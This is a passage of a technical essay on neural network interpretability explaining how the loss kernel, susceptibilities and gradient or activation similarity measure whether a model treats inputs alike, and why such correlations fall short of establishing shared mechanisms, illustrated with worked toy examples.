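# From functional correlation between inputs to causal claims in neural network interpretability

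## What it means for a model to treat two inputs alike

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs are mostly right. Because nobody picks the weights individually, the people who train a network usually can't say how it gets from an input to an answer. Researchers in interpretability try to find out. Some look for pairs of inputs that a trained network treats alike, on the theory that such pairs probably share something inside the network.

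"Treats alike" can mean several things, though, and they are easy to run together. Take a photograph of a fluffy fur coat and a photograph of a fluffy animal. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, matched images like these to each other in Inception-v1, an image classifier from 2014 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Somebody who hears of the match might take it to mean any of the following:

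1. The model's losses on the two photographs move together. Disturb the weights a little, and if the model gets worse at the coat, it tends to get worse at the animal too.
2. The same components serve both photographs. Some part of the network does work that the model needs for the coat and also needs for the animal.
3. The same computation serves both photographs. That part works out the same thing in each case (that there is fur here, say), and the rest of the network uses the result in the same way.

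Each claim says more than the one above it, and Adam and colleagues measured only the joint movement of the losses.

### From losses to components

A loss measures how wrong a model is on one input. For a classifier, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.3. Training lowers the total loss over all the training inputs, but each input still has its own loss.

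We can change all the weights at once, by amounts small enough that the network still does well on its training data overall. We then record the loss on the coat and the loss on the animal, and repeat the process thousands of times. The functional correlation between the two inputs is the degree to which their losses rise and fall together. The loss kernel is the table of loss covariances for every pair of inputs in a collection.

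Two images can have a high functional correlation even if the network doesn't recognise them in the same way. Adam and colleagues found this with images that carry the same label. The network's last set of weights turns its internal signals into a score for each label, and noise in those weights can push the losses on all images of one label up or down together. The effect is strong enough that ten steps of their disturbance procedure recovered the labels perfectly from an untrained network, which could not recognise anything. Two such images do share a component in a thin sense, the final weights for their label, but they share it regardless of what is in the pictures.

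The coat and the animal have different labels, so this explanation fails for them, but others remain. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In*, an essay whose examples come mostly from the same Inception-v1, that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies could be highly correlated and still differ in important ways. Suppose the model relies on the texture detector for the coat and the body detector for the animal, and both detectors take their input from the same early detectors of fine lines. Disturbing the line detectors would then hurt the model's performance on both photographs, although the network has no single "fur" component that it uses for both.

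### From components to computation

A component is any part of the network that a researcher chooses to study. In an image classifier, it may be a neuron or a layer. In a language model, it is often an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another, or a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. When the network runs, each component outputs numbers called activations. These change from one input to the next, while the network's weights stay the same.

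Olah and colleagues use "circuit" for a subgraph of the network made up of features and the weights that connect them. Features are the properties of the input that neurons, or combinations of neurons, respond to. A circuit is supposed to support a fuller account, called a mechanism, which names the components, the quantities they compute and the steps by which these produce the output.

To find out whether a model uses a component to process an input, a researcher has to intervene, which means changing the component and observing the output. Interpretability researchers mostly use two kinds of intervention. Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of neurons detects fur. Ablation means deleting the neurons' output, or replacing it with a neutral value such as its average, to see whether the model now fails on a photograph of a fur coat. Activation patching means replacing that output with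 the same neurons' activations on another photograph, such as one of a smooth leather jacket, and measuring how far the model's answer shifts. If the same ablation makes the model do worse on both the coat and a furry animal, but not on most other pictures, that is decent evidence that the model uses the same component for both.

If ablating a component damages a model's answers on two inputs, that is evidence that both depend on the component. It is weaker evidence that they share a computation, because one component can do unrelated jobs. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in Inception-v1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether some subtle property shared by cats and cars might explain this, they generated images that excite the neuron as much as possible, and found eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Ablating that neuron might well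 damage the model's answers on both a cat and a car, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model processes them in the same way.

The same network also processes some inputs differently before giving them the same answer. It handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways, which run side by side over three layers and inhibit each other. Later neurons then respond to either orientation. So whether a photograph of a dog and its mirror image use "the same components" depends on the layer.

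Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared how GPT-2 Medium handles two kinds of prompt. In one, Matthew and Robert have fun at school, Robert gives a ring to somebody, and the model should continue with "Matthew". The other lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. To find a circuit for each task, they patched activations from altered prompts into attention heads, starting with the heads closest to the output and working backwards. Of the 32 heads they counted as most important, 25 (78%) were in both circuits.

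The two circuits begin and end alike. Early heads register that a word has occurred twice ("Robert" in one prompt, "pencil" in the other), and late heads, which the paper calls mover heads, copy a word from the prompt into the answer. The middle step differs:

- With the names, a few "inhibition heads" steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and Matthew is what remains.
- With the colours, "content gatherer heads" pass along which object the question is about, and this steers the mover heads towards the right colour.

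The two signals have opposite signs. The inhibition heads are also active on the colour prompts, but there they spread their signal over all the colour words, and patching other activations into them made the model's answers slightly better. Someone who had observed only that these heads are active in both tasks would have concluded the opposite of their real role in one of them.

Merullo and colleagues stress the similarity, with good experimental support. When they adjusted four heads so that the colour circuit behaved more like the name circuit, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed in the ways that the name circuit predicted. At a coarse level of description, the model performs the same computation on both prompts, since it detects a repetition and uses it to choose what to copy, but at the next finer level the computations differ. Anyone claiming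 shared computation therefore needs to specify the level of detail, which isn't necessary when claiming only that losses are correlated.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The gap between correlated losses and shared mechanisms is an example of the gap between correlation and causation, for which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the standard vocabulary. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Association concerns P(y | x), the probability of y given that we see x. Intervention concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y given that we set x ourselves. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different.

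For example, a shop's sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. But however long the records are, they aren't enough to predict what will happen if the shop doubles its prices, because customers will react to the new prices, and whatever raised prices in the past may also have affected sales. A pricing experiment can answer that question, but it can't show what a particular customer who left without buying anything at the doubled price would have bought at the old one. Pearl argues that information at a higher level can also answer questions at the levels below it, but information at a lower level can't answer questions at the levels above.

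Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these levels to interpretability. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | What the researcher does | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Checks whether activations at some layer predict refusal | Refusal can be read off from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
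| Intervention | Sets those activations to a chosen value and counts refusals | Changing this layer changes refusal, on the prompts tested | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether it holds for new kinds of attack |
| Counterfactual | Takes one prompt on which the model wrongly complied and asks which change would have made it refuse | This change would have worked on this run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

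The layer's activations could be associated with refusals even if the layer does nothing to produce them, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both. Intervening on the layer rules this out. Joshi and colleagues place ablation and activation patching at the intervention level. They caution that if ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour, the circuit has an effect, but intervening elsewhere may produce the same effect.

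Functional correlation is awkward to place on this scheme. Disturbing the weights is an intervention, and Adam and colleagues even call their procedure a "weight-space analogue" of ablation. But they disturb all the weights at once, and the kernel records only how the two losses varied together. Imagine a shop that changes every price at random each week for years and finds that sales of toothpaste and floss rise and fall together. If it keeps only the two sales figures and throws away the price lists, it can't tell which price was responsible, or whether the same price affected both. It has established only an association between the two products' sales. Likewise, the disturbed weights are a common cause of the changes in loss for the coat and the animal, but the correlation alone doesn't show which weights mattered.

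### Exploring and confirming

A different distinction concerns when researchers form their hypothesis. It goes back to the American statistician John Tukey, who thought his field had put a great deal of effort into testing hypotheses and too little into finding them. He called the search for patterns without a fixed hypothesis exploratory data analysis, and compared it to detective work. Confirmatory analysis then assesses how strong the evidence is. Tukey wrote that finding the question is often more important than finding the answer, in the abstract of his 1980 article *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory*, which the teaching site CAUSEweb reproduces. He also called the "picture-examining eye" the best available finder of the wholly unanticipated, in a passage from the same article reprinted in the blog post *Tukey quote I half-remembered*.

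Computational research has adopted the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory work in much the same form. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier et al., 2025) describes exploratory work as a way to discover questions for confirmatory work to answer, and requires a confirmatory hypothesis to be clear, testable and falsifiable.

Adam and colleagues used a loss kernel to compute correlations among 10,000 images, or about 50 million pairs. Anyone who searches that many pairs will find some that look meaningful, and a few of those will be coincidences. The fur coat example is a good reason to suspect that the network has a fur detector, but testing that idea requires separate evidence, because this example suggested it.

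Not every statistician accepts the split. *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that graphs and p-values are both ways of checking a model against data. This seems right about the techniques, since a graph can refute a prediction and people often search data for low p-values without a prior hypothesis. But it doesn't address whether someone stated the hypothesis before looking at the data used to test it, which is what matters for the fur coat.

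Tukey's distinction between exploration and confirmation does not correspond to Pearl's distinction between association and intervention. A researcher can explore by intervention, ablating every head in a model without a hypothesis to see what breaks. If she instead predicts that fluffy slippers will correlate with fur coats and confirms this on newly collected photographs, she has still shown only an association. A claim about mechanism needs both an intervention and a prediction made in advance.

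### What the loss kernel is for

Adam and colleagues present their method as an "exploratory tool for discovering structure in data" rather than a confirmatory tool for testing a mechanistic hypothesis. Among the limitations, they state that the kernel reveals "functional correlation, not causation". It is useful for discovering related behaviours and generating hypotheses for more targeted work, for instance by picking out pairs of inputs that deserve a circuit-level analysis.

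Elsewhere, the paper goes further and introduces the kernel as a measure of whether a network processes two inputs similarly. It also takes a positive correlation as evidence that the model treats them similarly. The word "evidence" is fair, but "processes similarly" sounds like a claim about components or even about computation, and none of the paper's experiments ablates or patches a component to support it. Most other methods of this kind measure similarity between activations, and the paper calls the kernel's relationship to that similarity a key open question.

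The kernel shows that the losses on the coat and the animal move together, which is a reason to investigate the pair further. This correlation doesn't establish whether Inception-v1 has a component that is necessary for both inputs, or whether that component does the same thing with each. The remaining questions are which further evidence would establish this and how much of it researchers already have.

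## How functional correlation between inputs is measured

To measure how much the losses on the coat and the animal change together, a researcher must first choose how to disturb the weights. Disturbances that are too large stop the network from recognising anything, so every loss rises at once, while disturbances in directions that don't matter leave every loss unchanged. Adam and colleagues chose disturbances that keep the network performing about as well as before.

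### Many weights, one function

Networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass the input through unchanged. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes, so we can learn little from the size of any one weight. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which changing two weights by u and v raises the loss by (u + v)². The loss stays the same whenever the two changes cancel, so the best solutions form a line rather than a point.

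Statisticians call such models singular, and the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to deal with them. Adam and colleagues borrow its idea of studying all the weight settings that do almost as well as the trained one, because the trained weights alone contain many accidents of training. This set contains every w for which L(w) − L(w*) is below some small limit, where w* is the trained weights and L(w) is the training loss summed over all examples.

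### The probe distribution

The set has as many dimensions as the network has weights, and it may include good solutions that look nothing like the network in question. Adam and colleagues therefore replace the hard limit with a gradual penalty and add a second penalty for distance from w*. The result is the probe distribution:

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) × exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and ‖w − w*‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. The first factor is larger for weights with lower training loss. The second is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the trained weights.

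β, the inverse temperature, sets how strict the first factor is. Papers usually quote nβ, where n is the number of training examples, because nβ is what multiplies the average loss. For ImageNet, the photograph collection on which Inception-v1 was trained, Adam and colleagues set nβ to 20. Of two weight settings equally far from w*, one whose average loss is higher by 0.1 is then e⁻² times as likely as the other, or about 14%. Standard Bayesian statistics would put β at 1, and ImageNet has over a million training images, so 20 is very lenient. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, who use the same kind of distribution to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, compare β to the resolution at which one views the loss.

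γ, the localisation strength, sets how tightly the draws cluster around w*. Under the Gaussian factor alone, each weight would stray from its trained value by about 1/√γ. At the value of 4,000 used for ImageNet, that is 0.016.

The choice of γ changes which inputs count as similar. At γ = 100, Adam and colleagues found that an image's most correlated partners tended to share its average colour. As they raised γ, colour mattered less, and the partners increasingly came from nearby categories in WordNet, the hierarchy of English nouns from which ImageNet takes its labels. The kernel stabilised somewhere between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500. The correlation between the coat and the animal therefore depends on β and γ as well as on Inception-v1. If a researcher adjusts γ until the partners look sensible, the fact that they look sensible isn't much evidence.

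It may also be hard to find a good γ for a large model. Ji and colleagues used the same kind of distribution to estimate a different quantity for Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. At the usual γ, the draws moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they made γ large enough to preserve the predictions, only the Gaussian factor shaped the draws, and the training loss had no effect. They instead disturbed one component at a time, within a region where they had checked that the predictions were preserved. Settings that work on Inception-v1 may therefore not carry over to a model of this size.

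### Drawing the weights

Nobody can draw directly from a distribution over millions of weights. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) does it approximately, by a modified form of training. Ordinary training takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way. SGLD adds a pull towards w* and some random noise:

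new w = w − (ε/2) × [nβ × (average gradient on the batch) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × noise

Here ε is the step size. The gradient keeps the loss low, the pull keeps the walk near the trained network, and the noise stops it from settling. With the ImageNet settings (ε = 0.00005 and γ = 4,000), the pull alone moves the weights a tenth of the way back to w* at each step. The weights the walk visits follow the probe distribution when the steps are very small, but only roughly at practical step sizes, which can leave artefacts in the correlations.

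Adam and colleagues ran 15 separate walks, discarded the first 100 steps of each and kept the next 500. This gave 7,500 slightly different versions of Inception-v1, all close to the original. They ran every version on the same 10,000 images and recorded its loss on each image. The training images guide the walks, but the images being compared can come from any source. These came from ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training set.

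### From a list of losses to K and R

The loss kernel is the covariance of these losses:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

where ℓ(z; w) is the loss on input z when the network has weights w. Suppose there were only four draws, with losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the coat and 2, 2, 4 and 4 on the animal. The mean losses are 2.5 and 3.

| Draw | Coat: loss minus mean | Animal: loss minus mean | Product |
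| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The products add up to 4. Dividing by one less than the number of draws gives K = 4/3, or 1.33. (Dividing by three and not four corrects for the fact that the means come from the same four draws.)

K increases with how much each input's loss varies, as well as with how closely the losses vary together. An input whose loss varies widely will therefore have large covariances with many others. When Adam and colleagues trained a network after giving 1,000 training images wrong labels, the loss variance averaged 2.14 on those images and 1.11 on normal ones. They suggest that memorising a wrong label requires a very precise setting of the weights, which small disturbances easily disrupt.

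To remove the effect of size, we divide by the two standard deviations:

R(z, z′) = K(z, z′) / √(K(z, z) × K(z′, z′))

K(z, z) is the variance of the loss on one input, which is 1.67 for the coat and 1.33 for the animal. So R = 1.33/√(1.67 × 1.33) = 0.89. R is called the functional correlation and always lies between −1 and 1. Because of the division, R can be high even for an input whose loss barely varies.

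An R of 0.89 from four draws would mean very little. Even 7,500 draws carry less information than 7,500 independent ones would, because each step of a walk starts from the previous one and neighbouring draws are similar. It is also unsafe to compare R between two stages of training, because the probe distribution changes along with w*. For this reason, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which uses the same correlation to study influential training examples, treats each value as local to one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights).

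### What the kernel has to do with gradients

If the disturbances are small, there is a simpler formula for K. Write δ for the change in the weights, g for the gradient of the coat's loss at w*, and g′ for the gradient of the animal's. To a first approximation, the disturbance changes the coat's loss by gᵀδ, which means multiplying each weight's change by the loss's sensitivity to that weight and adding up. It changes the animal's loss by g′ᵀδ. The losses at w* are constants and drop out of a covariance, which leaves

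K ≈ Cov[gᵀδ, g′ᵀδ] = gᵀCg′

where C is the covariance matrix of the weights under the probe distribution. C records how far each weight moves and which weights move together.

If every weight moved equally far and independently, C would be a constant multiple of the identity matrix I, and R would be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. This cosine, called gradient similarity, takes much less compute than the full kernel because it needs only one gradient per input and no sampling. The full kernel differs because the training loss restricts some weights more than others. When the training loss is roughly a quadratic bowl around w*, C = (βH + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. H describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction, and weights move less in the steeper directions.

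In a network with two weights, suppose two inputs have gradients g = (1, 1) and g′ = (1, −1). The gradients are equal for the first weight and opposite for the second, so their similarity is zero. If γ = 25 and the training loss adds 75 to the stiffness of the first weight and nothing to the second, the variances are 1/100 and 1/25, so K ≈ 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03 and R = −0.6. R is negative because the second weight, for which the gradients are opposite, varies more. Raising γ to 2,500 makes the variances nearly equal and brings R to −0.015, close to the gradient similarity of zero. So as long as the approximation holds, the loss kernel becomes gradient similarity when γ is large.

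Kreer and colleagues stress that approximating the loss as a quadratic bowl is invalid for deep networks, whose flat directions are the reason for using singular learning theory. The sampled covariance also includes effects of curvature that gᵀCg′ leaves out. One of these is positive whenever both losses curve upwards, because any large enough disturbance then raises the loss on both inputs. Two inputs with nothing else in common could therefore show some correlation.

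Gradient similarity can also be defined without the loss. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) measure how much a training step that changes the network's output on one input would change its output on another. They object to loss-based measures because these depend on the training criterion as well as on the network, which causes problems when labels are wrong. For example, if a classifier is given two identical copies of a photograph, one labelled cat and the other dog, it must process them identically. But whenever its output shifts towards "cat", one loss falls and the other rises, so R is close to −1. Two inputs can therefore have a strongly negative functional correlation even when the network processes them identically.

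### What happens when an example counts for more

A covariance over disturbed weights also answers a question about training data. Give training example i a weight vᵢ in the total loss, normally 1, and let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the network's weights. Then the average of φ over the probe distribution changes with vᵢ at the rate

dE[φ]/dvᵢ = −β × Cov[ℓᵢ, φ]

Raising vᵢ shifts probability from weight settings with a high loss on example i to those with a low loss, so if φ tends to be high where ℓᵢ is high, the average of φ must fall. The identity is exact under mild conditions, and Kreer and colleagues call it the Bayesian influence function when β = 1.

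Let φ be the loss on the animal, and the right-hand side becomes −β × K. In the four-draw example with β = 1, raising the coat's weight from 1 to 1.01 would lower the average loss on the animal by about 0.013. (If the coat isn't in the training set, its weight starts at 0 and the same rule applies.)

Each entry in the loss kernel therefore equals the effect of an intervention on the training data, measured on an average over the probe distribution. It gives no information about any component. It also doesn't guarantee what would happen if somebody retrained the network with the coat counting for more, because ordinary training may not behave like the probe distribution. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use such responses to choose training data, and they call the correspondence between ordinary training and this distribution a hypothesis, not a theorem. When Kreer and colleagues checked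 their influence scores by retraining, the scores did well on a small image classifier and poorly on a small language model.

Classical influence functions, which come from statistics, measure the same effect at the single best set of weights. The influence is −g′ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient on example i. H usually has no inverse for a neural network because of its flat directions, so practitioners add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. With β = 1 and γ as that multiple, the result equals the gradient form of the kernel with its sign reversed.

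### Susceptibilities: which component responds

The kernel compares two inputs and leaves out the network's parts. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, keep the covariance but replace one of the inputs with a component. They study language models, which read a context x and predict the next token y (a word or piece of a word). For a component C, such as an attention head, they freeze all the other weights and define φ_C(w) = L(w) − L(w*), with L now the average loss. This is how much the model as a whole suffers when only C is disturbed. The per-token susceptibility is

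χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

where ℓ_xy is the loss on predicting y after x. By the same reasoning as before, χ also measures how φ_C would respond on average if the training data contained slightly more of "x followed by y".

Because of the minus sign, a susceptibility is negative when the disturbances to C that hurt the model overall hurt this prediction more than most. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that C helps to predict y, and say that C "expresses" the token. They take a positive value as a sign that C "suppresses" the token, by favouring another continuation or making this one less likely. For example, some heads had positive susceptibilities on repeats of the phrase "Prior Art" in a text, which Baker and colleagues interpret as suppression of the tendency to copy earlier text.

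"Suppresses" may be too strong. The formula subtracts L, and the analysis then subtracts each head's average from its values, so a positive value can mean that the token's loss rises less than a typical token's. Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities with the change in each token's loss when they ablate the head, and found very little correlation. They conclude that susceptibilities carry information that ablation doesn't. The low correlation also means that one can't infer the effect of an ablation from a susceptibility.

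A token's susceptibilities across all the heads form a vector. Two tokens with similar vectors respond similarly to disturbances throughout the network. This comparison is more specific than a single R, which could be high because of any of the network's weights.

### What the measurements cost

The ImageNet kernel took three hours on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. Running 7,500 networks on 10,000 images each takes 75 million runs, in addition to the sampling. Adding images later requires running every sampled network on them.

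Susceptibilities take more compute because each component needs its own set of draws. For a language model of only 3 million weights, Baker and colleagues used 16 A100s for 50 hours each. They estimate the cost of covering every attention head at about $2,000 for one checkpoint of Pythia-410M and $5,000 for one checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. Most research groups could afford this, but studying how susceptibilities change over training multiplies the cost by the number of checkpoints.

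### Comparing activations instead

Running the unmodified network once on each input and comparing the activations takes far less computation. The simplest version computes the cosine between the two inputs' activations at one layer. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to approximate the first one's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Two inputs count as similar if they share active features.

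| Measure | Two inputs are similar when | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation similarity | Their activations at a chosen layer point the same way | Whether later layers use those activations |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | The same features are active on both | Whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, and whether the model uses the features |
| Gradient similarity | The same small change in the weights helps both | How freely each weight can move without harming the model |
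| Loss kernel | Their losses move together over the sampled weights | Which components are responsible, and internal differences that don't affect the loss |
| Susceptibility vectors | Disturbing each component affects both to a similar degree | What the components compute |

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works one level up and compares whole tables of similarities. Given two tables K and L for the same inputs, it centres each one and computes

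CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. A value of 1 means the tables have the same pattern. Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, does much the same with tables of dissimilarities, usually by correlating their entries. Both methods can show that two layers, or a network and a brain, organise a set of inputs alike overall. A high score can hide disagreement about any particular pair, such as the coat and the animal.

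Activations and gradients are not unrelated. Charpiat and colleagues show that, in a simple network which uses each weight only once, gradient similarity is itself a sum over activations:

similarity = Σᵢ λᵢ × aᵢ(x) × aᵢ(x′)

Here aᵢ(x) is activation i on input x, and λᵢ depends on how strongly the neurons that read this activation affect the output on both inputs. Ordinary activation similarity uses the same products but fixes the λs by hand, for instance at 1 for the chosen layer and 0 for every other. Suppose a layer registers how bright a photograph is, and nothing after it uses that information. Two bright photographs will look alike to a cosine at that layer, while in the gradient version brightness has a λ of zero. (In a convolutional network like Inception-v1, which applies the same weights all over the picture, the formula compares sums over positions.)

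In practice the two approaches can disagree a good deal. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 ways of tracing a language model's output to its training documents, across seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Some methods compare gradients and others compare internal states. The paper uses CKA to check whether the methods arrange the same documents in the same way. Methods of the same type mostly agreed, but agreement between types was low and depended heavily on the task. The comparison doesn't include a kernel sampled with SGLD, so it is relevant to the loss kernel only through the gradient approximation.

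Clustering tokens by susceptibility finds some of the same patterns as activation-based methods. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped 780,000 tokens by their susceptibility vectors in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters, half of which matched a sparse-autoencoder feature. The autoencoders came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, so some of the mismatches may be due to differences between the models rather than the methods.

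## What a correlation does and does not imply about mechanism

Suppose we have measured R for the fur coat and the furry animal, found it clearly positive, and trust the sampling. We might then be tempted to make any of three causal claims:

1. Disturbing the weights changes both losses.
2. Giving the coat more weight in training would change the model's loss on the animal.
3. The model has a mechanism that serves both photographs.

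We know from the experiment's design that disturbing the weights changed both losses, because the experimenter drew the weights at random and ran the network on the same two photographs each time. The weights would also be the cause of any change in the loss on an unrelated photograph, such as one of a teapot. R shows that the two losses changed together, but it isn't needed to establish that the weights caused the changes.

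The claim about training is a prediction, which the identity from the previous section guarantees only for averages over the probe distribution. Kreer and colleagues add that nobody has a rigorous way to choose β and γ, and that the usual convergence guarantees for SGLD may not hold for singular models, which could bias the estimates however many draws one takes. One can still test the prediction by retraining the model.

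Neither claim establishes that one mechanism serves both photographs. Tracing the correlation to a single component wouldn't establish it either, as the inhibition heads showed. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports another case in GPT-2, where one attention head performs the same function whichever name comes first in prompts like the one about Matthew and Robert, but relies on different incoming signals for each order.

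There is one special case in which a fact about mechanisms does determine the correlation, and it's worth going through in full.

### Separate weights give zero covariance

Adam and colleagues prove that if a model solves two tasks with entirely separate weights, the losses on the two tasks have zero covariance. Split the weights w into two sets, w_A and w_B, and the training examples into two tasks, A and B. Assume that the loss on any example from task A depends only on w_A, and the loss on any example from task B depends only on w_B. The total training loss is then a sum of two parts:

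L(w) = L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B)

The probe distribution contains the factor exp(−βL(w)). The exponential of a sum is a product, so this factor splits into exp(−βL_A(w_A)) × exp(−βL_B(w_B)). The penalty for distance splits in the same way, because a squared distance is a sum over individual weights:

‖w − w*‖² = ‖w_A − w_A*‖² + ‖w_B − w_B*‖²

Collecting everything that involves w_A into one factor and everything that involves w_B into another gives

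p(w) ∝ p_A(w_A) × p_B(w_B)

This means that w_A and w_B are independent under the probe distribution. Take an input z from task A and an input z′ from task B. The loss on z is a function of w_A alone and the loss on z′ is a function of w_B alone, so the losses are independent too. The average of their product is then the product of their averages, and

K(z, z′) = E[ℓ(z) × ℓ(z′)] − E[ℓ(z)] × E[ℓ(z′)] = 0

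The proof uses the following assumptions:

- No weight affects the losses on both tasks.
- Every training example belongs to one task or the other. An example that needed weights from both sets would stop the total loss from splitting.
- The penalty for distance has no term that mixes the two sets. The Gaussian in the probe distribution satisfies this because it is equally wide in every direction.

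The measured R also has sampling error. Even with 10,000 independent draws, it will typically differ from zero by about 0.01 when the true value is zero.

The proposition implies that if K is not zero, at least one of its assumptions is false. So a clearly nonzero covariance rules out a model that handles the two inputs with separate sets of weights and whose whole training loss splits into a term for each set. It doesn't show which assumption failed or which weights are responsible.

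This rules out very little, because hardly anybody believed the assumptions. Inception-v1 passes every photograph through the same first layer of filters, so we already know that the coat and the animal share weights. Adam and colleagues call it "somewhat unrealistic" to expect deep networks to keep distinct mechanisms in disjoint sets of weights. They suggest that mechanisms might separate only after a change of coordinates, when we describe the network by combinations of weights rather than by individual weights.

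### Three small counterexamples

Interpretability researchers usually want to reason in the opposite direction, from a correlation to a mechanism. Networks with two or three weights are enough to show how this inference can go wrong. In each example below, the two losses we compare vary linearly with the weights, so the gradient formula for K is exact.

#### A shared output weight

Let the weights be a, b and c. The loss on the coat has gradient (1, 0, 2), and the loss on the animal has gradient (0, 1, 2). So a matters only to the coat, b matters only to the animal, and c is an output weight that moves both losses. If the three weights vary independently and by the same amount, then, in units of their common variance,

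K = (1 × 0) + (0 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 4

Each loss has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so R = 4/5 = 0.8. The network recognises the two photographs with different weights, and the high correlation comes entirely from c. If both losses had a gradient of 3 instead of 2 with respect to c, R would be 0.9.

The prediction about training can still hold here, because training harder on the coat adjusts c, which also changes the loss on the animal. A retraining experiment could therefore confirm the prediction without showing that the network recognises fur.

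A different network could have only two weights, with a gradient of (2, 1) for the coat and (1, 2) for the animal. Again K = 4, both variances are 5, and R = 0.8, but here both photographs depend on every weight. The two networks have identical loss kernels, so no analysis of the kernel could tell them apart.

Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish an equivalence class. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In our example, an intervention on *a* alone would distinguish the two networks, because changing *a* affects only the coat's loss in the network with three weights but both losses in the network with two.

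#### Cancellation

If the gradients are (1, 1) for the coat and (1, −1) for the animal, and the two weights vary independently and by equal amounts, then K = 1 − 1 = 0 and R = 0, although the losses on both photographs depend on both weights. Raising the first weight raises both losses, while raising the second raises the coat's loss and lowers the animal's, and on average the two effects cancel. The same gradients gave a negative R in the previous section because the two weights varied by different amounts.

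If a and b are independent Gaussian variables with the same variance, a + b and a − b are fully independent, so no other statistic computed from the two lists of losses can reveal the common weights either. Adam and colleagues' change of coordinates also works here. If we describe the network by the sum and the difference of its weights, each photograph's loss depends on only one coordinate, a different one for each. But ablating the first weight still changes both losses. Whether the two photographs share anything therefore depends on whether we consider individual weights or combinations of them.

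Something similar may happen in trained networks. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to add and multiply modulo 97. Both tasks used the same number symbols and the same two layers, with a separate output stage for each. Xu then measured the cosine between the gradients of the two tasks. It depended on the weight decay, a training setting that controls how strongly the weights shrink towards zero:

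| Weight decay | Cosine within a task | Cosine between tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.24 to 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.76 | −0.17 to 0.18 |

At the lower setting the cosine between tasks is around zero, even though both tasks run through the same layers. On its own this doesn't prove cancellation, since each task might rely on different weights within those layers. But when Xu kept only the larger half of the changes that training had made to the weights, accuracy fell to chance, which makes it unlikely that either task lives in a small private set. (These are gradients during training, with no sampling from a probe distribution, so they bear on R only through the gradient approximation.)

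#### Selection

The last example breaks the assumption that the total loss splits. Let the coat's loss depend only on a and the animal's loss only on b, so that they have no weight in common. Add a third training example with loss (a + b)²/2. Under a unit Gaussian with β = 1, the probability of a pair of weights is proportional to

exp(−(a² + b²)/2 − (a + b)²/2) = exp(−(a² + ab + b²))

This is a Gaussian in which a and b each have a variance of 2/3 and their covariance is −1/3. Their correlation is therefore −0.5, and so is the correlation between the losses on the coat and the animal.

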